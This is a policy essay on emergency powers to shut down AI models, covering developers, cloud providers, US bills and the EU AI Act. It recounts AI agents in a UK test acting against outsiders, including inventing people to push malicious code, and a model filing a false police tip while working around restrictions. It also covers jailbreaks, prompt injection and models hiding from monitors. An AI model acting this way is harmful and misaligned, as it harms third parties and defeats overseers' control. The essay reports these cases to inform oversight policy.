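Most of the strongest AI models run as online services on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a customer's request, suspend the account or withdraw the model from all customers. Many organisations also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with access to software and often the internet. These organisations can stop their machines or cut their network connection.

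Cloud providers, which rent out computers, can suspend a customer's machines, and their contracts usually allow this when a customer is causing harm. But they generally can't see what the customer's software is doing, so somebody has to tell them which machines to stop.

| Who | Within minutes | Within hours | Within days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Block an action, end a task or suspend an account | Withdraw a model from all customers | Fix the model and restore it |
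| Deploying organisation | Stop the agent's machines or cut its network access | Search its records for similar cases | Warn the people affected and help them clean up |
| Cloud provider | Suspend machines that somebody has identified | Trace related accounts | End the customer's contract |
| US government | Ask the company to act | Order a withdrawal, if an existing law can be made to fit | Seek a warrant or court order |

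The last row has exceptions. The director of the National Security Agency can order emergency measures on the government's own classified systems, and the August 2026 cybercrime memorandum lets two officials approve operations against foreign criminals. Neither power covers a commercial model that malfunctions on its developer's computers.

Having the authority to switch off a model doesn't guarantee the ability to do it. One supporter of new legislation, quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, points out that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they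 do this. Stopping the model then requires finding every copy, each of which has its own operator.

### Three days to notice, an hour to stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop its own agents in July 2026. It was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To see the models' full capabilities, it had given them internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

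AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unapproved actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a Claude model made by the US company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

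The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They didn't need a minister's approval or an emergency power because the machines belonged to the institute.

Pre-delegated authority could therefore have saved at most an hour out of about three days. Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, as it did on 11 September 2001. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the test as it ran. It acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

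In the meantime, other people limited the damage. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Neither person had an official role or would appear in a government's emergency plan.

Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left on other people's systems. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to delete that material and warn the users the agents had contacted. A shutdown order addressed only to the developer or the tester would not have covered either task.

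Even with better instructions, some means of stopping the model from outside is still necessary. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But AISI found that the faulty prompt didn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

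### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took much longer to discover a smaller incident. On 9 October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude models acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

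In one July case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But the company took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported.

The police received the tip in July but had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had records that could have shown this but hadn't noticed. For two months, neither the people with the power to respond nor the people affected knew that there had been an incident.

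Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like the institute's shutdown, this needed nobody else's permission and was easy to reverse.

Companies can also automate the first step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a reactor's automatic shutdown, it responds only to warning signs that engineers chose beforehand. In AISI's test, the agents already had permission to use the internet, so a check for unexpected access would not have caught them.

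### The letter of 12 June

The US government's fastest action against an AI model came a month before those incidents. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

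The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated one that could help make a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the administration issued the order only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

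Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. That weakens the safety explanation but doesn't disprove it, since officials may have believed this jailbreak was unusually dangerous.

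Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that an official had told Axios the model had to stay unavailable until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take weeks. So officials were trying to prevent attacks that users might carry out later, and apparently no attack was under way.

Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

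### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, so it suits an emergency. But nobody had established that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export.

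Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation that covers military intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China. But the letter restricted all foreign nationals and didn't identify any military intelligence use. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

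Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department has also traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

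Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But in a comparable case, the regulations don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

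Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyber weapons. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers better than blocking every foreign user. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

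The legal argument against the order looks stronger, at least for ordinary users. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls about a week later. An official who has to stop a model for two or three weeks may not need a legal theory that would survive a full court case.

### An improvised power

The terms of a pre-delegated power are set before the emergency. Before 12 June, officials had published no standard for how dangerous a model must be, what evidence would prove it, or how a company could get a restriction lifted. The letter used an existing legal form that had never been applied to an AI model.

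Transformer called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" because it rested on one report of a jailbreak, with no agreed testing process. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the motive was safety or retaliation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described export control as "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the government.

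Customers got no warning or transition period before the withdrawal, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks. A mistaken shutdown can therefore do lasting harm even though the developer can later turn the model back on, because an attack may succeed in the meantime.

Critics of the order mostly accept that the government needs some such power. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concedes in *The Trump Administration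 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The order soon changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But companies had just seen Anthropic lose two products, so they had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

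The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In August, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) published a letter asking the administration what standards and legal authorities it would use for future restrictions. Developers can't prepare to meet a standard they don't know, and officials who have to invent one during an emergency may choose badly.

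### A duty to report is not a power to act

US states have moved faster than Congress, but mainly by requiring developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

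Neither law lets the officials who receive a report order the developer to shut the model down. They can seek fines if a company breaks the rules, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. An early report could still help, because officials could warn likely targets or press the company to act. But AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert. A developer in the same position could wait another 71 hours before informing New York and still meet the state's deadline.

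Many incidents would never produce a report. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, stolen weights and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A false tip that landed in a spam folder would almost certainly fall outside it, even though small failures like this can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm.

The European Commission has a stronger power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

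The Commission's procedure is better suited to a persistent danger than to one that develops overnight. It can evaluate a model and demand documents, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure. The Commission can instead accept binding commitments from the provider to reduce the risk. Each step makes a mistaken recall less likely, but together they could take weeks or months. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

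### What Congress might add

Two years before the June order, Akash Wasil and colleagues assessed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users defeating a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They found gaps and urged officials to write response plans in advance, as they already did for terrorism and pandemics. The June dispute closely resembled the third threat, with cyber weapons in place of biological ones, and officials still had no agreed procedure.

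Two bipartisan bills from July 2026 would create a legal authority to stop AI incidents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

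A covered incident could be one in which a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It could also be one in which a model conceals its actions from a monitoring system or interferes with an instruction to shut down, even if nobody is hurt. These broader triggers are sensible because they would let the secretary act before a disaster, but a department might also apply them to a trivial case.

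The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the power to the commerce secretary. The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of AI incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without first warning the company if there were no time.

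| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of commerce, after consulting an under secretary |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk exists |
| Expiry of an order | None set | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
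| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | Within three days |
| First review | Petition to the same department within 48 hours; answer within five days | Hearing within the same department; decision within 30 days of the request |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary even before issuing a provisional order without warning, but wouldn't need the under secretary's agreement.

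Either bill would give companies more certainty than they had in June, but neither is designed for an incident that unfolds in minutes. Both give the decision to a cabinet secretary, as Obama's emergency cyber clause did, and neither names a duty officer who could act if the secretary were unavailable. The secretary would also have to learn of the incident, and both bills allow days for that. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give a licensed outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk up to 72 hours to refer it.

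The FRONTIER Act has the better time limits, because the secretary couldn't repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. But the secretary could renew a final order indefinitely, much as the energy secretary keeps renewing the order for the Campbell coal plant. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June, and a similar order could end in that time without a judge ever considering whether the evidence justified it.

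The FRONTIER Act would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use that risk to justify another letter like June's, but they might still try export controls if they gave a different reason.

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it probably doesn't cover the AISI incident. It may also not cover a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill, in which an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The exclusion protects useful research, but a test connected to the internet can harm outsiders just as a commercial product can. The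 FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers development and internal use, so it could apply to such a test if the danger were great enough.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the year. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January but that Trump has threatened to veto their legislation.

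## How much of the model carries over to AI incidents?

Under either of the July bills, someone who noticed at two in the morning that an AI model was attacking outsiders would have to reach a cabinet secretary. A duty officer with standing authority could act sooner, which would help in some AI incidents but do little or no good in others.

Delegations have tended to work when five conditions hold. The responder can recognise the trigger, can reverse the action if it proves wrong, and controls the thing that needs stopping. Trained people are on duty, and their decisions leave a record that others can review. ERCOT's operators in Texas broadly met all five in 2021, though restoring power could not undo the harm the cold had done. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio in 2003 fell short on recognition, control and training.

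### Which incidents meet the conditions?

AI has no single measure like the frequency that grid operators watch, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's server leaves traces, such as unexpected logins. When agents running on a hosted model (one on computers its provider controls) attack outsiders, there is therefore a recognisable trigger, as long as somebody is watching. The use of stolen credentials is usually recognisable too, because the activity on a customer's account is likely to change abruptly when a thief uses its access keys to run agents.

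Slow manipulation has no clear moment for responders to act. Suppose a model nudged millions of users towards one supplier or one candidate over several months. No single conversation would look alarming, and the evidence would be a statistical pattern that researchers could dispute.

Signs of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can be just as hard to read. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes two ways escapes from test environments might stop. Training might remove the tendency to escape, or it might produce a model that tries only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reported escapes in both cases.

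The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary act when a model conceals an "intention" from a monitoring system. An official would have to infer what the model was going to do, much as troops in Afghanistan had to judge whether a man digging beside a road had hostile intent.

Two proposals from November 2026 are even vaguer. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The next day, three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that the published summaries don't specify what evidence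 would meet either standard.

Suspension is usually easy to reverse, because a provider can quickly restore a hosted model or an account. Deleting a model's weights would be harder to reverse and would also destroy evidence. The Kill Switch Act would require a company that received an order to preserve the weights and operating data. Suspension helps less against slow manipulation, because it doesn't undo changes already made to users' views.

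Model weights mostly fail the control test once people have downloaded them, so Maldonado (2026) argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that any required testing of open models should happen before publication. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified copies of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. That would stop a company from evading an order by renaming its product, but it wouldn't help anyone find copies that other people have downloaded.

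One proposal would give governments some control over those copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed making AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Chips already in use without that feature would keep running.

Staffing depends more on institutions than on the type of incident. A provider can keep engineers on duty all night, but nobody is required to monitor a copy of a model that a hobbyist or a criminal runs at home. Government would have to build its own team. In a 2024 study of emergency preparedness, Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, a response unit, regular drills, and inspectors based inside the companies. Researchers would need months to study slow manipulation, so a night shift couldn't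 do that work.

Hosted models can also leave good records. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026), an article on how government agencies should govern AI, recommends logs that cover inputs, model versions and human decisions and reveal any tampering. It also recommends contracts that guarantee investigators access to a supplier's records. Somebody must still read the records, as Anthropic's two-month delay over the false police tip showed.

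| Condition | Hosted model attacks outsiders | Stolen credentials drive agents | Downloaded weights | Slow manipulation | Disputed misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable trigger | Yes, with monitoring | Yes, with monitoring | The attack, perhaps, but often not the model behind it | No | No |
| Reversible action | Mostly | Mostly | Often not | Yes, but users stay misled | Yes |
| Control | Provider | Provider, until the thief changes accounts | Whoever runs each copy | Provider | Provider |
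| Trained people on duty | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Needs researchers | Needs researchers |
| Reviewable record | Yes | Yes | Only if the user kept one | Yes, but hard to interpret | Yes, but hard to interpret |

Only the first two kinds of incident suit a duty officer. Better monitoring could make some cases of manipulation or misalignment suitable too, but a duty officer cannot settle questions on which researchers disagree.

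### A draft power for a duty officer

The delegation below is illustrative. It assumes that the officer works for the government of the country where the provider operates.

| Part | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Holder | The duty officer at a national AI incident desk, which trained staff run day and night. No sub-delegation. |
| Trigger | Agents on one hosted model are taking unauthorised actions against outside people or computers. Serious harm is under way or likely within hours. The provider can't or won't stop it in time with a narrower step, such as suspending accounts. Two independent sources must confirm the unauthorised actions. |
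| Permitted action | Ordering the provider to suspend that model's internet-connected agents for up to 24 hours. |
| Ceiling | One model, and agents only, so people can still chat with it. The officer must ask the minister before cutting off agents that hospitals, emergency services, utilities or registered network defenders rely on. The officer may not enter the provider's computers or order the deletion of weights or logs. |
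| Report | Immediate notice to the minister, the provider and a judge, with written evidence within four hours. The provider preserves weights and logs and warns affected customers. |
| Expiry | The order lapses after 24 hours, and the officer may not repeat it on the same facts. The minister may extend it once, by 72 hours, with the judge's approval. The grant lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. |
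| Review | The judge must rule within 12 hours and may end the order. An outside investigator publishes a report within 90 days. |

The trigger depends on what agents have done, so the officer does not have to judge what a model intends. The requirement to try a narrower step first comes from the reactor rule. The judge has 12 hours because the three working days that British commissioners get would outlast the order.

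Existing proposals contain several of these parts. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders that restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the commerce secretary would have to lift it once the company met them.

But the July text of the FRONTIER Act bans other federal restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed this draft as a separate law, the ban would bind the duty officer too, unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. Under the ban, the officer could stop agents that were robbing small businesses, but would need the commerce secretary to act if the same agents threatened thousands of lives. Congress could avoid this by writing the officer into the Act.

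### One attack at three speeds

In this invented example, someone hides instructions on a popular web page at 2:00 on a Sunday morning, and AI agents that read the page begin to follow them.

**Harm in seconds.** One of the agents has administrator access to a payroll company's computers. It deletes the backups and then the records in 40 seconds. An alarm reaches the provider at 2:03 and the officer at 2:15, too late to save anything at that company. The officer could still protect other customers if more agents were reading the page. Only a limit set in advance could have protected the payroll company, such as software that blocked any deletion of backups until a person approved it.

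**Harm in an hour.** The agents instead use a software flaw to break into 300 small companies. At five a minute, they would finish at 3:00. At 2:10 the provider's monitoring raises an alarm and a victim calls. The provider's engineer on shift may suspend single accounts, but the agents belong to hundreds of customers, and the executive who could stop them all isn't answering. The engineer calls the incident desk at 2:18. The officer compares the two reports and at 2:30 orders the provider to suspend the agents, which it does at 2:35.

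| Who has the authority | Agents stop | Companies breached | Companies spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's engineer | 2:12 | 60 | 240 |
| The duty officer | 2:35 | 175 | 125 |
| A minister who must consult two colleagues | 3:35 | 300 | 0 |

Because the officer can act sooner than the minister, 125 more companies are saved from being breached. But the engineer could have saved almost twice as many if the provider had delegated the decision to its night shift. If nobody had noticed for three days, as happened to AISI, every row of the table would show 300 breaches.

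**Harm in a week.** This time the agents quietly collect about 20 passwords a day. An analyst notices on Monday afternoon, and by Tuesday morning the provider's engineers disagree about whether the cause is the model or the customers' settings. Ministers can meet that evening. If the officer waits six hours for them, the agents will collect about five more passwords. A 24-hour suspension might lapse before anyone understood the problem. The officer should ask the provider to preserve its logs, warn the customers and leave the decision to ministers.

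Only the middle case clearly justifies the officer's power. It requires an attack that somebody notices within minutes, that continues for perhaps an hour or more, and that the provider doesn't stop on its own.

### Is the real delegation to software?

Some critics of human oversight think this window is closing. Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that supervision becomes a formality when a system acts by default at machine speed, and that nobody has really authorised whatever the system finishes before its supervisor can intervene. Pentagon policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli says it provides no mechanism to ensure they do so in time.

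Oktenli's main example is a cyber attack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group got round a model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the intrusion against roughly 30 organisations, and people took part at only a few points.

The article includes no timings, so it doesn't show how long defenders had to respond. In the AISI and police-tip cases of July 2026, people had days or months to notice and didn't. Those cases support better monitoring more than faster decisions. But seven months after the 2025 disclosure, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months, so past delays may be a poor guide to future ones.

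Oktenli would put the check outside the model, where an attacker's prompts can't reach it. Software would hold a high-stakes action for a fixed period and cancel it unless somebody with authority approved it. An agent could act alone when the stakes were low and the action was reversible. This design would probably have saved the payroll company in the invented example.

Companies already sell parts of this. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers a product called Agent Kill Switch, according to Axios. Operators can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

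Cancelling by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to open them. Oktenli also concedes that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which checking each step individually will miss. A person reading the whole log might spot the pattern, given enough time.

Software and human responders work better together. Software can pause a suspicious agent within seconds, and a person can decide within minutes whether to release it. In the fastest attacks, though, the outcome depends on software settings that someone chose months earlier. Those settings are a kind of standing authority, and the law could treat them that way by requiring a company to name the person responsible for them, log every pause, and regularly review false alarms and missed attacks.

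### Faked emergencies and real outages

An attacker might try to provoke the officer into taking a model offline. For example, a criminal gang that wanted to rob companies defended by AI agents could use stolen accounts to make other agents on the same model attack other targets conspicuously, then rob the companies while their own agents were offline. The draft's requirement for two sources wouldn't prevent this, because the conspicuous attack would be real. Suspending the stolen accounts first would help, and so would the protection for registered defenders. A gang with thousands of accounts might still succeed against companies that hadn't registered.

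Some opponents think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip for telephones with a built-in way for US officials to listen in. It warns that mandatory controls could add new weaknesses to many systems at once. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes a similar position.

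Their case is strong against a switch that officials could operate remotely, or against licensed chips, because anyone who stole the keys could shut down many computers. It is weaker against an order that the provider's staff carry out with controls they need anyway. Somebody could still impersonate the officer, so the staff would have to confirm each order through a separate channel.

A correct order can also hurt people who depend on the AI model. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable in June 2026. Maldonado expects that careful customers will pay for backup suppliers and that foreign governments will see American AI as something Washington can cut off without warning.

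Narrower measures were available. Commerce eventually restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted US institutions, which Maldonado takes as proof that it could have limited access this way from the start. The Kill Switch Act would require officials writing its rules to consider intermediate steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The draft's exemptions serve the same purpose, but they don't protect a small business whose orders stop for a day.

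Maldonado would also require the government to show that a dangerous capability isn't already available from open or foreign models before restricting an American one. The test makes sense for a jailbreak, because users who want the capability could get it from another model. It makes less sense for agents in the middle of an attack, because stopping them prevents harm regardless of what other models are available.

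The British government's objection has the same limit. It rejected an emergency switch in September 2026 because blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available abroad, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). An order to the provider would stop the agents everywhere, but a British officer might have no power over an American company. Britain would need an agreed way to ask an American counterpart for help.

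Under one British proposal, data centre operators would need equipment that let them obey a shutdown order and would hold emergency exercises, TechRound reports. This would give Britain power over machines on its own soil, but shutting down a data centre could also cut off customers unconnected to the incident.

### Could officials use it against a company they dislike?

Governments might use pre-delegated authority over AI to avoid ordinary checks, and recent history makes that worry reasonable. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's June executive order on AI relies on broad discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

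TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, though that finding did not settle the dispute.

A 24-hour order is poorly suited to a long campaign against a company, because the officer can't repeat it on the same facts and a judge must rule within 12 hours. But one day can matter a great deal if it falls just before a share sale or a product launch. The officer should therefore be a career official whom ministers can't dismiss for refusing to issue an order. The government should also publish the number of orders each company receives, so outsiders can see if one is being singled out.

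Officials without a specific power may also abuse a vaguer one. LawAI, a research group on AI law, wants Congress to legislate so that officials don't have to improvise again as they did in June, when they used export controls and the company got no due process. A narrow law would reduce the risk only if it also stopped officials from using export controls when they couldn't meet its test. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this.

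### Or should the companies do it?

The people who best understand a model work for the company that built it. The Canary Institute doubts that the Commerce Department has much relevant experience, and points out that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary for AI security no investigative powers or money. Only about five companies would have outside assessors with a duty to refer imminent dangers to the secretary. The same office would also have to write several sets of regulations within 180 days, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A November update would add an Office of AI Security, according to Bureau of AI.

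To apply a narrow trigger, an officer needs to be able to read a log and notice when a provider's account doesn't fit the victim's, but doesn't need to match the companies' expertise. ERCOT's operators didn't have to know why each power plant had failed before they cut demand. An officer who can't check a provider's account could act on a false report, as the *Vincennes* captain did, or approve whatever the provider suggests. Regular drills with the companies would help, as would inspectors who already know the companies' systems.

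Some opponents of a state power would rather put duties on developers. The CyberScoop article proposes mandatory testing by simulated attackers, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. Maldonado would have the government start the way software companies already handle security flaws, by telling the company privately, giving it time to fix the problem and escalating only if the fix fails. That suits a jailbreak that nobody is exploiting yet, but an attack in progress may leave no time for it.

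Duties on developers would also help in a fast attack, because the company is closest to the controls. Existing law requires little of them here. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them to keep that ability. Newsom's November recommendations call for both verified containment procedures and a shutdown power for the state.

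Bureau of AI advises companies to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of incident, document how to disable each important system and how long that takes, and then practise. A legislature could require companies to take these steps and to authorise the night shift to act. Customers could demand the same in their contracts, but those contracts would not protect third parties whose servers the agents attack.

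*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also argues for a government power. It warns that a developer who spots a dangerous fault in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A shared list of emergency contacts would solve the problem of reaching them without any new power. Persuading them is harder, because a provider loses revenue when it suspends its agents, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it waits. Liability can correct that incentive, but only if the company expects victims to trace the damage to it and win in court.

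ControlAI also imagines an emergency involving several companies at once. The officer in the draft could issue a separate order for each model that met the trigger, but could not shut down a whole industry as a precaution. A minister would have to make that decision, because a mistake would cut off far more people.
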